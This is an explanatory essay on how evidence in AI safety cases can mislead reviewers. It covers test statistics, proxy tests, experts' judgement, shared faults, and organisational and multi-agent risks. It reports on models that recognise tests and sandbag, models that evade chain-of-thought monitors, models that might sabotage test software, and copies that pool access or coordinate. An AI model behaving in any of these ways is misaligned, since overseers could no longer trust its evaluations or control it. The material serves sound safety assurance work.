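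Smaller claims within a safety case are better for testing stated confidence than claims about catastrophe, whose outcomes may take decades to appear or may never appear. DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, and later tests could have confirmed or refuted part of that. Anthropic told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought, then found that this might be wrong. If companies had attached a confidence level to a few hundred statements like these, a reviewer could check whether about nine in ten of the claims given 90% confidence turned out to be true.

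With 100 such claims, a reviewer could probably tell 90% from 80%, since the expected number of false claims would be 10 at 90% and 20 at 80%. The reviewer couldn't tell 99.3% from 98% with the same number of claims, because the expected numbers of false claims would be 0.7 and 2. The claims would also need to come from different projects, because one bad test could make twenty of them false at once.

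The record would have to mark claims that nobody checked. Otherwise a company that never looked for its mistakes would appear to have excellent judgement. Even reviewers with a good record on filters and test scores might be badly calibrated about a kind of harm that has never happened.

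## Which evidence do argument structures handle poorly?

Some evidence about AI is too weak to support the claim, however good the reviewer's track record or the diagram. The remedy is more research or a more modest claim. In other cases the evidence is adequate, but the diagram leaves out something a reviewer needs, such as the evidence's date or what it has in common with other evidence. An extra label or side-claim may be enough to fix this.

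### Clean test results

The team behind the medical assistant found no unsafe answer in 3,000 tests. This doesn't show that the assistant never gives one, but it limits how often it can. Suppose each test question is an independent random sample from the questions patients ask, and the assistant answers a fraction *p* of those questions unsafely. The chance of *n* safe answers in a row is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

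```
(1 - p)^n      =  0.05
n x ln(1 - p)  =  ln(0.05)  =  -3 (approximately)
p              =  3/n (approximately)
```

The last line uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, which is very close when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. If all 3,000 tested answers are safe, the upper bound on the rate of unsafe answers is about 1 in 1,000, because at any higher rate there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no unsafe answers. A bound of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 safe answers with no unsafe ones. If patients ask the assistant a million questions a month, a rate just under 1 in 1,000 would still produce nearly 1,000 unsafe answers a month.

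A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 1 in 630 for this test. After correcting the assistant, the team needs new questions to restore the old bound, because it will have chosen the correction to pass the original 3,000.

Tests often break the assumption of independence. If the team made its 3,000 questions by putting each of 30 drug names into each of 100 sentences, and the assistant's mistakes depend mostly on the wording, the team has in effect run about 100 tests. The bound is then closer to 3 in 100.

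The sample also has to match real use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, discuss the need to sample from the operational profile, which is the mix of inputs a system will meet in service. Suppose 2% of patients' questions concern children and the team tested none of these. If the assistant gets one in ten of them wrong, its overall failure rate is at least 1 in 500, twice the supposed upper bound. A reviewer who knows nothing about those answers has to allow for all of them being unsafe:

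```
0.02  +  0.98 x 1/1,000  =  0.021, or about 1 in 48
```

Thirty million more questions about adults would bring this down only to 1 in 50. The rule doesn't apply when someone is trying to trick a model, because an attacker looks for the questions the model gets wrong.

CAE and GSN can both represent all of this. The claim "does not recommend unsafe doses" suggests stronger evidence than the team has. A reviewer can ask the team to replace it with "gives an unsafe dose in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers to questions like these, with 95% confidence", and to state the untested share of questions beside it.

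### The limits of black-box testing

Some systems have to be far safer than 1 in 1,000. Civil aviation aims to keep catastrophic failures to around one per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say that aircraft engineers rely on a strong understanding of how their software works, which they check with code reviews, analysis and tests. Nobody has that understanding of a large AI model. Developers therefore depend on black-box methods, which examine a model's answers without explaining how it produces them. Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods deliver "very low confidence", and that a developer can't reach the standard for critical systems just by trying harder with everyday methods.

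Their account of aircraft accidents suggests that test evidence has a further limit, since a test can't reveal a danger that its designers never thought to include. They know of no modern accident caused by software that failed to meet its safety requirements. The accidents came from flaws in the requirements themselves, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose engineers hadn't dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

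Bloomfield and Rushby prefer arguments from design where possible. A nuclear power station can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. That argument is more convincing than a calculation that such an explosion is unlikely. For AI, they recommend adding a *guard*, a simpler component that engineers can check thoroughly and that blocks dangerous outputs. The medical assistant's guard might compare every dose with the national formulary before a patient sees it. The safety case would then depend mainly on the guard, including for questions nobody had tested.

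However, the guard has to recognise the drug, the dose and the patient's age in ordinary writing, which may itself require AI. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this problem. It also affects self-driving cars, because a guard can't prevent a collision without detecting the other vehicle.

*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) contrasts its approach with the "trustworthiness" perspective, in which researchers seek assurance about the model itself. It describes this perspective as a shift from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and considers that a shift in the wrong direction. But a developer of a general-purpose model may have little choice but to seek assurance about the model. No simple guard can tell whether a research agent has chosen a subtly misleading experiment, so a safety case for that agent needs evidence about the agent itself.

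A defender of capability tests could also say that the rule of three is the wrong standard for an inability argument, because the rule concerns rare failures and the argument concerns a missing skill. A person who can't read music won't play a sonata correctly even once in a million attempts, and a few well-chosen exercises are enough to show it. This reply is good when a model fails even the easy tasks, but weaker when the model sometimes succeeds, because an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would probably fail all 100 attempts in a test, yet someone who ran it 5,000 times would have a 99% chance of at least one success.

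Black-box tests can support an inability claim when the margin is wide and the testers have brought out the model's full ability. If a model may already have the dangerous skill, the developer needs a guard or another independent protection, because a long run of good behaviour provides little evidence about the risk of a catastrophe that might happen once in ten million years.

### Proxy tests and transfer to deployment

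Most inability arguments rely on proxy tests, such as hacking exercises. Bloomfield and Rushby separate what a test *measured* from the *useful* claim an author draws from it. For example, an author might find that a model solved 12 of 40 exercises and conclude that it can't help a novice attack a water company. That conclusion needs a theory of why results on the exercises predict whether the model can help with the attack, and Bloomfield and Rushby think AI evaluation lacks such theories.

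The reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* broke this step into three questions:

- Does the test measure the intended ability?
- Did the model reliably do badly on it?
- Would the model also do badly in deployment?

The tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the middle question. A model might fail to edit a configuration file because it lacked persistence or skill with tools, even if it understood its situation. The tests also recorded only what the model did, so they couldn't show whether it missed an opportunity or noticed it and did nothing.

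A failed capability test is harder to interpret than a successful one. The UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could carry out supply-chain attacks in simulated environments, Forkast reports. The model wrote malicious code, created fake identities and pushed malware into software repositories. This is strong evidence that it has these skills, though not that it would use them against a real target. If it had failed, a reviewer would still have wondered whether it would have succeeded with a better set-up or a more patient user.

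A CAE diagram handles proxy tests quite well, because the author has to draw a substitution step and can attach to it the claim that the proxy resembles the real task. Evidence for that claim is harder to find. Testers could give several models both the cheap exercises and a few expensive, realistic simulations. If all the models that scored below 30% on the exercises failed the simulations, and most of those above 60% succeeded, the exercises would have some predictive value. Testers would have to repeat the comparison for later models, which may have been trained on similar exercises.

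### Models that recognise tests

A language model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, either by deliberately underperforming on a test of ability or by acting well on a test of conduct. Engineers inspecting a bridge can usually assume that the inspection itself doesn't improve the bridge's performance.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against covert behaviour before acting. Covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from a user, fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models often reasoned that someone might be testing them, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. A safety case that cited only the 0.4% figure would omit the possibility that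 some of the improvement disappears outside tests.

The problem persists in newer models. According to Forkast, Apollo found signs that GPT-6 Astra knew it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. Six days after releasing the model, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The company told readers to consider the results alongside the remaining failures, the findings on test awareness and the limits of its monitoring.

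A reviewer can estimate how much test recognition matters by excluding the tests the model recognised. If a model behaved well in 3,000 tests but recognised 41.1% of them, 1,767 remain, and the rule of three then gives an upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour of about 1 in 590 instead of 1 in 1,000. Even this bound is optimistic, because the model may have recognised other tests without writing anything about it, and the tests it didn't recognise may have been the ones with the least temptation to misbehave.

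Test recognition is an undercutting defeater for every behavioural test. In a tree, the author has to attach it to each test separately, and a reviewer who sees it beneath only one may assume the others are unaffected. The author could fix the diagram by adding a single side-claim, "the model behaves the same when it doesn't suspect a test", and linking it to every result that depends on it.

It is hard to support the side-claim that a model doesn't behave differently when it is being tested. Testers can build tests from real conversations, compare the model's behaviour in tests it did and didn't recognise, or look for the same problem in records of actual use. To check for sandbagging, someone outside the test team can secretly give it some models trained to underperform and see how many it catches. If the team catches only half, its failure to find sandbagging in the real model is weak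 evidence that the model isn't sandbagging. The DeepMind reviewers add that tests of stealth are useful only for a limited time, since a sufficiently stealthy model would defeat them.

### Chain-of-thought records

Developers also look for dangerous intentions in a model's chain of thought. An expert told Fortune (2026) that reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out how its models came to attack Hugging Face in July. If a chain of thought contains a plan to break the rules, that is good evidence of the plan, but the absence of one is harder to interpret because the model may have left it out.

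How strongly a clean transcript supports the claim that a model behaved well depends on how often bad reasoning would show up in it. Suppose a model that misbehaves leaves incriminating text 95% of the time, and one that behaves well never does. The well-behaved model is then 20 times as likely as the misbehaving one to produce a clean transcript. If misbehaviour leaves incriminating text only 60% of the time, the ratio falls to 2.5. The transcript and the evidence node that refers to it look the same in both cases.

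*OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) describes an OpenAI study of 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. The models mostly couldn't follow simple instructions about their chains of thought, such as to avoid certain words or write only in lower case. In early 2026, a developer could reasonably have cited this as evidence that models would struggle to disguise their reasoning.

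Six months later, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could detect misbehaviour from GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the finding that monitors with full context did significantly worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI said models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions.

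The overview also gives reasons for caution about that finding, which came mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid its reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests that the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. A developer could therefore argue that the new model is safer overall, but would need other evidence to replace what the chain of thought used to provide.

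One possible replacement is to monitor a model's actions. Astra's misbehaviour was easier to detect from its actions alone than GPT-5.6 Sol's, according to Forkast. A model can conceal less in its actions than in its reasoning, but a monitor may recognise a harmful series of actions only after the model has carried out most of it.

The decline was partly foreseeable. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". Astra uses a *looped Transformer*, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its work before writing anything. Several experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and taking the technique further.

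When a safety case relies on a model's chain of thought, the weakness is mainly in the evidence, because nobody can yet verify that a chain of thought includes all the reasoning that matters. To make this weakness visible, the safety case should state how often monitors caught planted misbehaviour by the same version of the model, next to any claim that depends on its chain of thought.

### Expert judgement and cited consensus

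Both notations let an author cite a paper or an expert's opinion in the same kind of box as a test report. The box doesn't show how many experts agreed, what question they answered, or whether they all relied on the same earlier paper.

DeepMind's claim of expert consensus about situational awareness shows how a citation can seem to support more than it does. DeepMind cited two sources on the need for situational awareness and three others on the level and type required. The outside reviewers found that two of those three were mainly about measurement. Those two showed that situational awareness exists and appears to increase with model size, but not how much of it is dangerous. The third came closer because it connected a model's knowledge of itself to its actions, but it didn't establish a threshold either.

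Bloomfield and Rushby's distinction between measured and useful claims also applies here. "These papers state that scheming needs some situational awareness" is a measured claim that anyone can check by reading the papers. "Severe harm needs at least this much situational awareness" is the useful claim, and the safety case's author has to explain how the papers establish it. If the author writes out both claims, a reviewer can see whether the citation supports the second.

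Argument structures can handle expert judgement poorly, more because of how authors use the notation than because of the notation itself. Sometimes expert judgement is the only evidence available. The author should then record each expert's reasons, interests and relevant experience, include experts who disagreed, and count experts who relied on the same study as one source.

### Evidence shared between branches

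A tree is good at showing that a claim has several supports but poor at showing what they have in common. In the medical case, three tests might appear in separate branches:

| Test | Source of questions | Graders | Test software |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives safe doses | Textbook | Team A | Version 4 |
| It notices allergies | Textbook | Team A | Version 4 |
| The filter blocks questions about children | Live questions | Team B | Version 4 |

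Suppose three tests in a safety case all use version 4 of the same software, which records a timed-out answer as safe. This single fault undermines all three tests, but a reviewer who examined each branch of the argument separately would see three reports that appear sound. Anyone who treated the tests as independent when calculating confidence would also overestimate it.

Both notations let an author link one report to several claims. But the three tests have three different reports, and what they share lies in how the team produced them. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar point about redundant systems. Building a second system independently of the first almost certainly makes the whole more reliable, but it is very hard to say by how much, because the two may not fail independently.

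The shared cause may be the AI model itself. A company that uses the model internally might give it access to the software that tests it. If the model sabotaged that software, every branch that relied on those tests could be wrong at once. The DeepMind reviewers count the testing software among the things a model could sabotage, and Barrett and colleagues also list attacks on the assurance infrastructure as a way for harm to occur.

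This is the clearest case of a fault in the notation, because each report may be good evidence by itself. A table like the one above is an easy remedy. A reviewer can read down a column, consider what would happen if that item were faulty and, if the answer is worrying, request a test that uses different questions, graders or software.

### Organisational conduct

Safety cases often depend on what a company will do later. A developer may promise to watch for misuse, keep its safeguards in place under commercial pressure and withdraw a dangerous model. The obvious evidence is a written policy, which shows what the company said it would do.

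In their counter-case about the organisation, the DeepMind reviewers pointed to four kinds of missing evidence:

| What the reviewers looked for | Why the test results depend on it |
|---|---|
| Control over changes to the model | A result for one version may not hold for the next |
| Protection of the test software | A fault or sabotage could produce false results |
| People with the authority to refuse a release | Commercial pressure could override a bad result |
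| Competent staff who can report problems without blame | Nobody may notice or mention a weak test |

The right-hand column shows why evidence about a company's conduct fits badly into a tree. If managers discourage staff from reporting bad results, the problem affects every test in the case, but an author would naturally put the company's conduct in a separate branch from the technical claims. One remedy is a separate argument that people produced the evidence honestly and competently, with a link to it from each item of evidence.

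An argument that relies on how a company will act needs evidence of how it has behaved. If a company claims it can withdraw a model within a day, a reviewer can ask for an unannounced exercise and time it. If an executive can veto a release, the reviewer can ask how often anyone has used the veto and what happened to the people who raised the objection. Past conduct is an imperfect guide, because the most important decision may involve far more money than any earlier one.

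The reviewers also recommend listing the company, rather than individual employees, as a safety case's author, because the company is responsible for releasing the model. Outsiders can then hold the company to the promises in the case even after the staff who wrote it have left.

### Harm from interaction

An author who divides a system into parts has to assume either that the parts don't interact or that the argument covers their interactions. This assumption may be false for AI agents. The DeepMind reviewers warn that copies of a model that can communicate, directly or through shared files, might together carry out a plan that no single copy could. Testing one agent at a time can't reveal this danger.

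Agents can also be dangerous as a group because of their combined access. The DeepMind reviewers point out that many copies of a model, each with limited permissions, may together have close to administrator access. If each of 200 agents can change a random 1% of a company's code, together they can change about 87% of it. Companies design their controls on employees to stop a lone insider, so those controls may miss a plan in which each agent's actions are harmless on their own.

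Bloomfield and Rushby describe a theory that many failures of complex systems happen when ordinary variations, each within normal limits, coincide without deliberate coordination and set off a disproportionate reaction. Dividing such a system into parts is a poor way to understand it. They also warn that a minor risk may become intolerable when people repeat it on a vast scale.

Responsibility is also divided. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know every product that will use it, and the company building a product doesn't know how the developer tested the model. Barrett and colleagues think these companies would benefit from a safety case for the model that they could include in their own, but developers don't currently provide one. Each side can therefore have a reasonable argument without anyone examining the combination.

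Reviewers can overlook interactions partly because dividing an argument into parts draws attention to each part separately. A reviewer can require a side-claim about interactions wherever the argument is divided, and treat it as an open defeater until there is evidence for it. Useful evidence would include tests with as many agents as the company plans to run, using the same shared files and accounts as in the planned deployment, and a calculation of what the agents could access together. The company can also reduce the danger directly, for example by giving agents separate credentials and limiting how fast they can act.

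### Evidence that expires

A test report can become irrelevant while remaining accurate. The March study of chains of thought still correctly describes the 13 models it covered, but it would be poor evidence for a claim about Astra. An ordinary argument diagram does not include a date after which reviewers should stop relying on a report.

Evidence about AI models goes out of date quickly, partly because developers are trying to change what it measures. DeepMind's safety case relied on its model lacking certain abilities, including situational awareness and planning. DeepMind had commercial reasons to improve these two abilities because they make a model more useful. The outside reviewers thought DeepMind should have stated what observations would invalidate the argument. They recommend that a safety case specify which model version, abilities and uses it covers, and which events require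 a new assessment, such as an update or a sudden gain in ability.

Carmen Cârlan and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to automate part of this in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*. They borrowed two tools from automated vehicles: safety arguments that software can check for consistency, and safety performance indicators, the measurements with thresholds that UL 4600 ties to claims. They illustrated the approach with the cyber inability template. Applied to chain-of-thought monitoring, it might work like this:

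1. The developer claims that monitors will notice serious misbehaviour, and links the claim to a test in which they caught 95% of planted cases.
2. It sets a threshold of 90% and repeats the test for each new version.
3. A new version scores 60%, so the software marks the claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it.
4. The software alerts the people responsible, who restrict the model, find other evidence or change the argument.

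People still have to make the decisions in the last step, so Cârlan and colleagues call the revision only semi-automated. Software can update an argument that was wrong from the start, and they stress that the original argument has to be correct, particularly when the possible harm is severe.

Bloomfield and Rushby agree that safety cases for AI will need frequent updates. They worked on a US defence research programme that automated parts of certification, and concluded from it that more automation is feasible, although some tools were still immature.

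Dynamic safety cases add the dates and triggers that the notation lacks, but the developer still has to repeat the tests, and the software can react only to changes that someone chose to measure. A threshold also helps only if the developer has time to act after it is crossed. Barrett and colleagues examined whether the fictional company RobotCorp could withdraw its coding agent in time. They considered that the agent's abilities might grow while the claim was still in force, and that the agent had already written code for products on sale. RobotCorp could mark the claim as expired and switch off the agent within minutes, but that code would still be running in its customers' robots.
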